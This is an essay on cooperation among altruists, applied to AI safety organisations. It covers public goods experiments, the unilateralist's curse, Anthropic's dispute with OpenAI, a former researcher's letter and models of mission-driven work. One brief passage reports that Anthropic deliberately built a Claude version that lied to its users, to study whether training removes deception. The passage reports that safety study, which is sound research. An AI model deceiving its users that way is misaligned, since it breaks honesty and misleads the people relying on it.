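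In another version, players could spend one token to fine another player three. Contributions in the random groups then rose from 9.5 tokens to 16.4, and the best of those groups gave about as much as the most generous sorted groups did without punishment. Punishment could therefore also get people to cooperate, though sorting saved the cost of the fines. A manager who can withhold a bonus has a similar tool, which a loose network of safety non-profits mostly lacks.

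Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, compared random groups with groups sorted by how much people contributed. They attributed the usual decline in contributions in random groups to cooperative players, who gave less after repeatedly meeting free riders. In the working-paper version, Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and colleagues (2004) report that sorting produced a statistically significant rise in cooperative players' contributions. Unlike the students in St. Gallen, these players didn't know they were being sorted.

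### Being alike and knowing it

The two designs suggest a way to separate the effect of having generous colleagues from the effect of knowing that they are generous. If knowing accounts for most of the benefit, a shared identity could help a team even when its members are no kinder than average. People who meet at a conference on AI safety might trust each other just because they expect everyone there to care about the same things.

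Junikka, Molleman and colleagues (2017), in *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, tested this with 240 people playing in groups of four. After ten rounds in groups that changed every time, a third of the participants went into random groups for 15 more rounds, and the rest went into groups sorted by how much they had given so far. The experimenters told only half of the people in sorted groups how the groups had been formed.

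Telling people that they had been grouped with similarly cooperative people made no detectable difference to how much they gave. In the first round after sorting, the most cooperative people gave 17.7 tokens if they were told and 15.6 if they weren't, a gap that could easily be chance. Junikka and colleagues note that two other research teams had also found no effect of such information. One possible reason is that people tend to assume others are like themselves, so a generous person who hears that her groupmates are generous learns nothing new.

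Sorting widened the gap in contributions between groups but didn't raise contributions overall. The clearest change was among the least cooperative people, who gave less than they did in random groups. Contributions fell over time in every class, including the most cooperative. Sorting also reliably changed who earned more. In random groups, generous people earned no more than stingy ones, but in sorted groups each extra token a person had given per round earlier was associated with nearly two more tokens of average earnings later.

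These results are much less encouraging than those from St. Gallen, where sorting raised the overall average by almost half. The measure of generosity may explain some of the difference. Gächter and Thöni sorted people by a single decision, and they mention an earlier experiment that used ten rounds of play and found no benefit. Junikka and colleagues also used ten rounds. After ten rounds, some generous people have stopped giving because they had bad luck with their groups, so the experimenter can no longer distinguish them from selfish people. This explanation fits all three results, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

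For the safety field, the evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes from who is on the team, and little from telling members that they are among friends. A culture of shared purpose can't replace careful selection, at least in these games.

But organisations can't select people as the experimenters did. Gächter and Thöni kept the sorting secret until everyone had made their first contribution, because people who knew about it might have given more to get into a better group. Job applicants know they are being selected, so selfish people who want a job at a safety organisation can say that they care about humanity's future, and have good reason to say it convincingly.

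Requiring people to give something up may identify cooperative people better than asking them whether they are cooperative. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2010) let players choose groups whose members gave up part of the return on tokens they kept for private use, with the lost money going to nobody. The groups that required more sacrifice attracted conditional cooperators and kept free riders away, and contributions rose. The idea comes from research on religious groups whose strict rules deter half-hearted members.

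Low pay at a safety non-profit could screen for altruism in the same way, but only among applicants who could earn much more elsewhere. It would also deter good people who have children to support, or who want to do the work but see no point in being poor.

*Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2006) gives another reason to look at what people choose. Many participants shared money when they had to play a sharing game, but far fewer shared when they could avoid the game at no cost. Some people, then, share when asked but would rather not be asked. Compulsory games therefore overstate how generous people will be when they can opt out. Safety researchers chose their field, which is some evidence of altruism, though some chose it for the interesting problems.

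### Cooperation without better people

If circumstances alone can make people cooperate, a company of ordinary people may cooperate as well as a team of altruists. Strong outside competition seems to be one such circumstance.

*The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) combined surveys of workers with a laboratory experiment. People who worked in firms that faced more competition trusted others more. People's trust also rose when competition increased in their state, and when they moved to more competitive industries. This last finding helps rule out that trusting people just end up in competitive firms, although people who change industry may differ from those who stay.

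In the laboratory, each group played a public goods game against another group chosen at random. A group collected its share of the pot only if it had contributed at least as much as its rival. This made giving riskier, because players could lose everything they contributed. They still gave more than in the ordinary game, their contributions didn't decline over the rounds, and afterwards they said they trusted people more.

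The experimenters assigned people to the competition, so differences in character can't explain the result. But the new rule also changed the incentives, because a token that lifts a group past its rival is worth far more than 0.4 to the person who gives it. The trust also may not last. Francois and colleagues say that permanent effects from such a short time in a laboratory "seem implausible", though they think years in a competitive workplace could have a similar effect. CIFAR's *More competition leads to increased cooperation* (2018), an article by the research institute where Francois is a fellow, is less cautious and suggests that outside competition can make a workplace healthier.

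In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) made the competition harsher by eliminating the lowest-earning groups, and contributions became very high. Start-ups face a similar threat of elimination, unlike most charities with a patient donor.

It also matters whether people compete within their own group or against another group. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game. Both kinds of competition made people more willing to trust, but competition within the group also made them less trustworthy. Researchers who compete with colleagues for authorship or promotion are in much the same position, whoever employs them.

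Working conditions can change how generous people are outside work. In *Prosociality spillovers*, Drouvelis and colleagues (2018) randomly varied the conditions under which people did a task, then unexpectedly invited them to donate to a local charity. Announcing everyone's performance publicly doubled the amount donated, and paying people as a group increased the share who gave anything. Neither condition had much effect on how well people did the task.

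These experiments weaken the case that safety teams have a special advantage. The frontier labs compete fiercely with one another, and their employees own shares that give them a common stake in their company's success. Both conditions should encourage ordinary people to cooperate. A safety team might still do better if it had both generous people and the right conditions, but generosity alone is little reason to expect it to outperform a well-run company.

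### From tokens to research

In a public goods game, putting a token in the pot always helps the group, so players never have to work out whether it's a good idea, though they may not want to do it. AI safety researchers do have to work out whether their research will help. They can work hard, share everything and still spend three years on a method that fails, or on one that mostly helps companies build more capable models.

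The most generous groups in St. Gallen gave about 30 per cent more than the best random groups. As a rough illustration, suppose that a like-minded research team puts in 30 per cent more effort than a mixed team, and that the mixed team picks a worthwhile project 60 per cent of the time. If a bad project is merely useless, the like-minded team still does more good as long as it picks well more than about 46 per cent of the time. But if a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good, the like-minded team has to pick well more than about 58 per cent of the time, so a drop of roughly two percentage points in its success rate cancels the benefit of its extra effort.

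Like-minded teams can make worse decisions because nobody disagrees. The standard way to study this is a "hidden profile", a problem that a group can solve only by combining what its members know. Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates. The first has four strengths, all known to everyone. The second has six, but each person knows about a different two. Everyone sees four strengths against two and prefers the first candidate. If they pooled their knowledge, they would see that the second is better, but since they already agree, they have little reason to keep talking.

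In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem of this kind with four candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed did significantly better, even when they all favoured wrong candidates, and better still when one of them favoured the right candidate. Disagreement helped mainly because it made people discuss the problem more intensively.

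Those groups had to make only one decision, and it had a clear right answer, while a research team may argue for years without finding out who was right. Disagreement can also take time from the team's work. But the experiment identifies a risk for like-minded teams, whose members can all be honest, hard-working and eager to share, and still fail to mention a fact that would have changed everyone's mind.

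Similarly generous people can hold different opinions. The experiments in St. Gallen matched people only by how much they gave. The members of a hidden-profile group all want to find the best candidate and disagree only about who that is. In principle, then, an organisation could hire generous people who disagree about almost everything else.

Safety organisations often look for people who care about the danger from AI. Field's survey suggested that these people tend to hold similar beliefs about how large the danger is, so hiring for concern also tends to select for shared beliefs. Members of such a team may argue about which research to do, but probably none of them thinks the team's basic purpose is mistaken.

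Conditional cooperation could make this worse. Players in the game can see exactly how much each person gave, but in a research team, someone who spends a month finding the flaw in a colleague's project may seem to have stopped helping. If colleagues mistake the critic for a free rider, they will give less in return, as conditional cooperators do, and the critic will learn to keep quiet.

Research also needs people with different skills, whereas participants in the experiments all contribute identical tokens. Gächter and Thöni end their paper with the example of a large American steel producer that paid bonuses to whole groups of workers and liked to recruit "farm boys", because managers thought their shared values would prevent free riding. They add that a successful team also needs the right mix of abilities. A steel mill can hire people for their shared values and then teach them to make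 steel, but a safety team that needs an experienced engineer and a good mathematician may not find both among people who already share its values.

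## Why altruistic organisations come into conflict

Organisations that want to help the world often disagree about what does good, unlike players in a public goods game, who all agree that putting a token in the pot does. Two such organisations can spend much of their effort working against each other even when both are full of generous people who share everything with their own colleagues.

### Two foundations and a shared cause

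Suppose two foundations each have a million dollars to give away. The first thinks the main danger from AI is terrorists using it to make a weapon, and the second thinks it is AI systems escaping human control. Each considers the other's favourite cause worthless, but both see some value in training new safety researchers. Each foundation believes it does 10 units of good by spending its million on its favourite cause. Both believe that a million spent on training does 7 units, whoever spends it.

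The table gives the total good done, first as the first foundation judges it and then as the second does.

| | Second funds training | Second funds its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| First funds training | 14 and 14 | 7 and 17 |
| First funds its favourite | 17 and 7 | 10 and 10 |

The two foundations face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each can add 3 units by moving its money from training to its favourite cause. Both therefore fund their favourites and end up with 10 units each, although each would have had 14 if both had funded training.

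Greater altruism wouldn't resolve the conflict. A foundation that cared twice as much about humanity would double every number in the table and make the same choice. By contrast, a sufficiently altruistic player in the public goods game gives everything, because she cares about the other players' money. The first foundation already cares about everyone, but it thinks the second is wrong about what would help them.

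Doubt can make cooperation easier. Suppose the first foundation thinks there is a probability *w* that the second is right and its own favourite cause is worthless. Spending its million on that cause then does 10 × (1 − *w*) units of expected good, while spending it on training still does 7, so training is the better choice once *w* is above 0.3. A foundation that is 70 per cent sure of its view can therefore cooperate without expecting to do less good, while one that is 95 per cent sure will defect and believe it is right to do so.

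*Effective Altruism and Free Riding*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trying to do good face this dilemma much more often than they notice. Donors can free ride even when they keep nothing for themselves. If they give only where their next dollar does the most good by their own values, they will tend to neglect causes that many other people also value and leave those people to fund them.

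The two foundations could avoid this conflict by agreeing to fund training and checking each other's published grants. If two AI companies agreed to slow down, they would find it much harder to check that the other was doing so.

### The most optimistic group decides

People who share values can also get in each other's way. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one member of a group can act for everybody.

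Suppose five laboratories independently discover how to make a model that designs viruses, which would help both vaccine makers and weapons makers. Publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory means well and has a 90 per cent chance of judging this correctly. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes would be 65 per cent.

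The laboratory that publishes is the one that most overestimated the benefits, though none of the five is reckless, and the other four can't take the method back. If the five had decided by majority vote, three would have had to make the same mistake for the method to be published, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent.

These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes, which brings the risk back down towards the 10 per cent risk from a single laboratory.

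Bostrom and his co-authors propose that someone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests, and could first talk to the others or consider why nobody else has acted. One objection is that whistleblowers also act alone, and a rule that favours the group's opinion would have silenced some who were right. The opposite problem arises when a single refusal can block a good action. If a beneficial slowdown needs all five laboratories to join, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41 per cent of the time.

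Starting an AI company is a decision of this kind. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google to lead the field. Other people who were just as worried thought another competitor would make matters worse, but they had no power to stop the company from being founded.

### Generosity that stops at the edge of the group

Experiments on parochial altruism suggest that people willing to make sacrifices for others often do so mainly for their own group. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) reports an experiment with two tribes in Papua New Guinea. One person divided some money with another who had none, while a third watched and could pay to fine the divider. The observers altruistically spent their own money to punish unfairness towards strangers, but they punished more when the victim came from their own tribe.

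People's bias toward their own group is usually modest. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, pooled many experiments and found that people cooperated about a third of a standard deviation more with members of their own group. The bias also seems to come more from liking insiders than from wishing outsiders harm. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) let members of two groups give to either a pot that helped their own group or one that also took money from the other group. Almost everybody who gave anything chose the first.

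This would be reassuring if AI companies could help themselves without hurting their rivals. In an older version of the game, people can help their own group only by contributing to a pot that also hurts the other group, and they do contribute. A race is more like that version, since a company can only be ahead if its rivals are behind.

### One company becomes two

All seven co-founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, several in senior posts, before starting the company in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. OpenAI declined to comment for that article, so this account comes largely from the people who left.

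Anthropic's founders took some steps that a purely commercial founder would not, such as planning to cede control of the company's board to a group of experts whose financial gain from its success would be limited. But they also believed that safety research needs advanced models. Vox describes a team deliberately making a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, that lied to its users, to see whether standard training would remove the deception, an experiment that requires a model advanced enough to deceive people.

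Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences but set the company's culture. The episode fits the unilateralist's curse fairly well, because one company's restraint made little difference once another was willing to go ahead.

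### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Both are capability work. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), written about three months after he resigned, describes how a company of altruists can end up making the race worse. Its web address contains what looks like another title, "the paradox of competitive altruism". He dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December, when it reached the press.

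Zarkesh thinks Anthropic selects for altruism, and is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But anyone who believes that Anthropic will do more good with powerful AI than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. They can then object to a safety measure that slows the company down on moral as well as commercial grounds, because it might let a worse developer take the lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind.

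Some arithmetic makes the argument easier to examine. Let L be the chance that the company leads, *q* the chance that things go well if it does, and *r* the chance that things go well if its rival leads. The overall chance that things go well is

L × q + (1 − L) × r.

Suppose L is 50 per cent and *q* is 90 per cent. A new safety measure would raise *q* to 95 per cent but slow the company down, cutting L to 40 per cent. If the company thinks well of its rival and puts *r* at 80 per cent, the measure raises the overall chance from 85 to 86 per cent, so the company should adopt it. If the company thinks less of its rival and puts *r* at 50 per cent, the same measure lowers the overall chance from 70 to 68 per cent, and a conscientious altruist would reject it.

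Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors. Much of its justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so a more charitable view of OpenAI would make its own work harder to defend. He believes individuals have this incentive too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He says he didn't appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* ("Departing Anthropic researcher: Amodei and Altman should sit down and talk"), he had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman.

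Someone who distrusts a rival will tend to see its safety measures as tactics. In November 2026 OpenAI promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using it to set shared limits on AI capability. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because the laboratories guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. He accepts that OpenAI may have picked a measure that suits it. But he worries that almost any such proposal is open to reasonable objections, and that Anthropic itself may be unable to tell whether it is acting on the objection or on its competitive interests.

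The objections here are good ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. According to IT之家, Zarkesh complained that Amodei had given it only one sentence. Anthropic's public response was less enthusiastic than Zarkesh wanted, but it was hardly hostile.

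The letter is one man's testimony. Zarkesh cites two safety policies that he thinks gave way to competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, under which a company doesn't store what customers send to its models. Zero data retention makes misuse harder to detect. Outsiders can see both decisions but can't easily tell how much competition had to do with them. People who leave a company also have a reason to remember it as misguided, just as those who stay have a reason to defend it. But others have given similar accounts. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a Washington Post account in which a former employee said that many of the staff think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. Kokotajlo heard much the same argument at OpenAI and called it "moral debt", so the reasoning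 evidently appeals to people on both sides of the split.

Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic's hawkish views on China have hindered international cooperation. Anthropic has argued that democracies should secure a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. A company with a long lead has time to stop and check its work, but the other side sees only an attempt to pull ahead.

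### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic on the grounds that it changes how its rivals behave. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that in his "Race to the Top", Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt it. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

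Amodei's most concrete example concerns hiring. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If this works as he describes, altruistic researchers can influence a laboratory by declining to work there.

The earlier arithmetic leaves out the effect of a rival copying the safety measure. The distrustful company put *r* at 50 per cent and rejected the measure. If its rival copies the measure and *r* rises to 55 per cent, the overall chance that things go well rises from 70 to 71 per cent, so even the distrustful company should adopt it. The case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on how often others copy what it does.

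It is unclear whether other companies copied Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have in place before training or releasing more dangerous models, in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so they might have written something similar anyway. The hiring story has a weakness too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they will fit in at Anthropic.

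Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can pull others upwards with more force, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the approach still works from behind, though less powerfully. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who attributes to Anthropic the remark that "you can't do safety from second place". That remark is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view. If second place is good enough, Anthropic has much less reason to push the frontier.

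Anthropic has made some choices against its commercial interests. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control. Zarkesh himself gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. He also praises its published alignment research and its work on regulation. Thezvi, however, says the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

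Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, the day he published his second essay. Pretraining of the next model would begin in January instead of November, to leave time for better security and alignment. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a second measure, an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable.

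A six-week delay can matter when, as Amodei says, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic postponed only one stage of training, but at that speed even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would make about as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace.

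Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues for scepticism about Anthropic's delay, because no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The author accepts that the delay is probably real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

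According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Each company thus says it has made sacrifices for the shared cause, but neither can see whether the other has sacrificed as much.

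### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 tests both accounts. The original policy committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since Amodei says such leads rarely last more than a few months, the new condition could excuse the company from pausing much of the time.

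The change is one of Zarkesh's two examples, and it is what one would expect if his argument is right. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is the one most likely to make a company lose its lead, so a company that sees its lead as a moral good will be under pressure to drop the promise.

The race to the top also seems to have run backwards on this point. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's unconditional pledge, and Anthropic later added a condition of its own, which made its policy more like OpenAI's.

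Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes a post from June in which the company warned that if slowing down "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". In the arithmetic, this is the case where *r* is low and the measure takes away a large part of L. Admitting that it wouldn't stop alone may also be more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break. But the argument depends on how careless its rivals are, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic can no longer judge that fairly, since its policy would be the same whether its fear of OpenAI was justified or self-serving.

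Anthropic's later conduct is more informative. Nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed a training run although no incident had forced it to, which is hard to explain if altruism had become a mere excuse for speed. But OpenAI had already paused in September, and Anthropic's models were at or near the front of the field. The autumn delay was consistent with the change Anthropic had in effect made in February, from an unconditional contributor to a conditional cooperator.

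Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the safety work by January. If a rival moves clearly ahead before then and Anthropic still waits, Zarkesh's account will look much weaker.

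## Mission-driven and profit-driven organisations compared

Quarrels between altruistic organisations would matter less if each got much more out of its staff than a commercial rival could. Economists have a precise version of this idea, in which belief in the work partly replaces money as a motivator.

### A worker who cares about the result

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organisations whose staff believe in a mission, such as public bureaucracies and private non-profits. A simple version of the model has one worker, one employer and one project.

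The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs her *e*²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. If the project succeeds, the employer gains π and pays her a bonus *b*. She also gets a private benefit θ from having advanced a mission she believes in. Her expected payoff is

e × (b + θ) − e²/2.

A little more effort brings her *b* + θ per unit and costs her *e* per unit, so she stops where *e* = *b* + θ. The employer keeps π − *b* from each success and can therefore expect to make

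(b + θ) × (π − b).

These two factors always add up to π + θ, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The best bonus is therefore (π − θ)/2, and the resulting effort is (π + θ)/2.

| Worker and employer | π | θ | Best bonus | Effort | Employer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent worker | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Worker who believes in the mission | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
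| Worker who objects to the mission | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Indifferent worker, richer employer | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The believer works a quarter harder than the indifferent worker for a bonus that is a quarter smaller. (For a charity, "profit" means the value it puts on the project's success, minus what it pays out.)

The last row is less encouraging for mission-driven organisations. An employer that gains 1.0 from each success gets the same effort from a worker who doesn't care about the mission. Effort depends on the sum of π and θ, so the mission gives an advantage only if it is worth more to the worker than the rival's extra revenue is to the rival. Even the poorer employer could get an effort of 0.5 from an indifferent worker by raising the bonus to 0.5. Its profit would fall only from 0.16 to 0.15, which a company in a hurry might readily accept.

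The model assumes that both sides can tell whether the project succeeded, that the employer knows how much the worker cares and can't fine her for failing, and that she has no better offer elsewhere. None of these assumptions describes AI safety research very well. The first fits worst, since nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen. An employer that can't verify success can't pay a bonus for it. The indifferent worker then makes no effort, while the believer still makes an effort of 0.2. Mission-driven organisations should therefore have their greatest advantage where results are hardest to measure.

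The model also assumes that the worker gets θ only from her own success. A pure altruist wouldn't care who did the work, so she would have little reason to hurry if a colleague was about to solve the problem anyway. The worker's motivation in the model is therefore closer to pride in contributing than to altruism.

### Experiments on mission and output

Comparing real employers can't show how much a mission adds to effort, because any difference could be due to who works at each one. *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2016) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to organisations, including ones they opposed.

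Carpenter and Gong (2013, working paper) surveyed the politics of students at an American college before the 2012 presidential election and brought 207 of them into a laboratory about two weeks later. The students first spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing letters to the college's donors, without pay, which showed their speed. They then spent 15 minutes on real campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio, for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Everyone received $20 for this, and about half also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

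| Letters completed in 15 minutes | $20 only | $20 plus a piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working for own side | 14.7 | 16.6 |
| Working for the other side | 6.3 | 11.8 |

Students who worked for their own side completed an average of 15.6 letters, 72 per cent more than the 9.1 completed by those who worked for the other side. Much of this gap comes from people who refused to help their opponents. About a third of the students assigned to the other side completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 assigned to their own. Among those who did any work, students on their own side completed only 19 per cent more, after adjusting for ability and background.

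Comparing enthusiasts with opponents also exaggerates what a mission adds, because a commercial company's staff are more likely to be indifferent to its goals than hostile. Few of the students were politically indifferent, so Carpenter and Gong looked at those who had kept all the money when the survey invited them to split $100 with a campaign. These students completed 12.8 letters on average, while the more committed students completed 15.8 for their own side and 7.3 for the other. A mission the students supported therefore raised output by about a quarter, and one they opposed cut it by more than two-fifths. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because students who kept the $100 may differ from donors in other ways.

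The indifferent students also responded to money. Carpenter and Gong estimate that a piece rate raised their output by 4.8 letters, and that students on the $20 wage completed 4.9 more letters if they were committed and worked for their own side. At 50 cents a letter, matching the mission's effect would cost an employer about $7.50 on top of the $20. That is a large saving for a non-profit, but a rich competitor can afford the extra pay.

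Students working for the candidate they supported didn't complete more letters if they had given that candidate more money. But students working for the opposing candidate tended to complete about half a letter less for every extra $10 they had given to their own. So an organisation that recruits on its mission may gain more by keeping out people who object to the mission than by looking for its most fervent supporters.

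In the simple model, a given bonus adds the same amount of effort whatever the worker thinks of the mission. Here the piece rate added more than five letters for students on the wrong side and about two for those on the right side. Students on the right side may have been close to their top speed, since the whole group had averaged about 14 letters in the unpaid round. Armoutihansen, Cassar and colleagues got a result closer to the model in *Efficiency Wages with Motivated Agents*. In their experiment, workers chose how much effort to make in return for a wage, and in one version their effort also produced a donation to charity. The donation raised effort by about the same amount at every wage.

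Other experiments found weaker effects of mission on effort. In *Pro-social missions and worker motivation*, Fehrler and Kosfeld (2014) set up a laboratory labour market and found that workers who could choose their job's mission made no more effort than a control group. They then ran a second experiment in which people chose between a job with their preferred mission and one without it. About a third took the mission job even when it cost them more. According to Carpenter and Gong's summary, effort rose, by 27 per cent, only when employers could screen for such people by offering less attractive pay. In their working paper, Fehrler and Kosfeld (2012) conclude that missions motivate relatively few workers, and that selection explains much of why mission-driven organisations have low wages and motivated staff.

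The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Carpenter and Gong chose an election because people would object to one of the sides, whereas nobody in Fehrler and Kosfeld's experiments had to work for a cause they hated. Fehrler and Kosfeld's workers also chose a level of effort rather than doing a task, and their effort helped a charity only through a donation. In two data-entry experiments by Tonin and Vlassopoulos, donations to a charity of the worker's choice raised output by 10 to 20 per cent, though in one of them only women responded.

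Employees' motivation may also depend on whether their employer seems sincere about its mission. *What drives motivated agents* reports an experiment in which workers cared mostly about whether the employer shared their mission, and less about whether their work served it. If that holds outside the laboratory, an employee who stops believing that the people in charge are sincere could lose much of her motivation even if her work stays the same.

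All of these experiments were short. Fifteen minutes of stuffing envelopes can't show whether enthusiasm survives a third year of failed research.

### Whether good pay attracts the wrong people

If only a minority of people respond to a mission, it matters a lot who applies. Many charities and governments fear that good pay will attract people who care mainly about pay. Three field experiments tested this during recruitment for jobs in poor rural areas, and their results differed.

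For *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Deserranno worked with BRAC, a very large non-governmental organisation that was recruiting women in Uganda as part-time health promoters. Promoters visit homes, give health advice and check on pregnant women. They receive no salary, but sell medicines, soap, salt and cooking oil at a small profit. Their earnings varied so widely that BRAC could truthfully advertise the job in several ways, according to the fuller account in Deserranno's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015). Each of 315 villages was randomly assigned one of three leaflets, which said that promoters earned "up to" 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), an average of 30,000, or "at least" 7,000.

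The high figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low one. Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while women who had volunteered were 36 per cent less likely to do so. BRAC preferred candidates who cared about the community, but it could choose only from those who applied. When Deserranno invited the new recruits to donate privately to a public health charity, those from the high-pay villages gave 55 per cent less than those from the low-pay villages.

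A separate survey of 6,844 women in other villages suggests why. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that about 40 per cent of those shown the low pay figure saw the job as a way to earn money rather than improve health, and that the high figure raised that share by 7 percentage points. The women knew neither the job nor BRAC, so they used the pay to guess what the work was for.

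Recruits from the high-pay villages were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Part of this was probably disappointment, because the job paid the same whatever the leaflet had emphasised. Controlling for how prosocial the recruits were shrank the effects on quitting by only 40 per cent. But the more prosocial recruits did stay longer, visit more households and give more antenatal checks. BRAC now emphasises volunteering more and money less when it recruits.

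In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) found that patients in Zambia benefited when recruitment attracted more ambitious health workers. In 2010 the government recruited health workers for a new civil service post in 48 districts. In half the districts, chosen at random, recruitment posters offered training and later careers such as nursing, and described medical experts as colleagues. In the other half, they offered the chance to help family and neighbours. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied rather than the career benefits they expected.

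To check this, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming the job's possible benefits. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38 per cent more weight on career opportunities than the other group did. After the training, the two groups' answers no longer differed.

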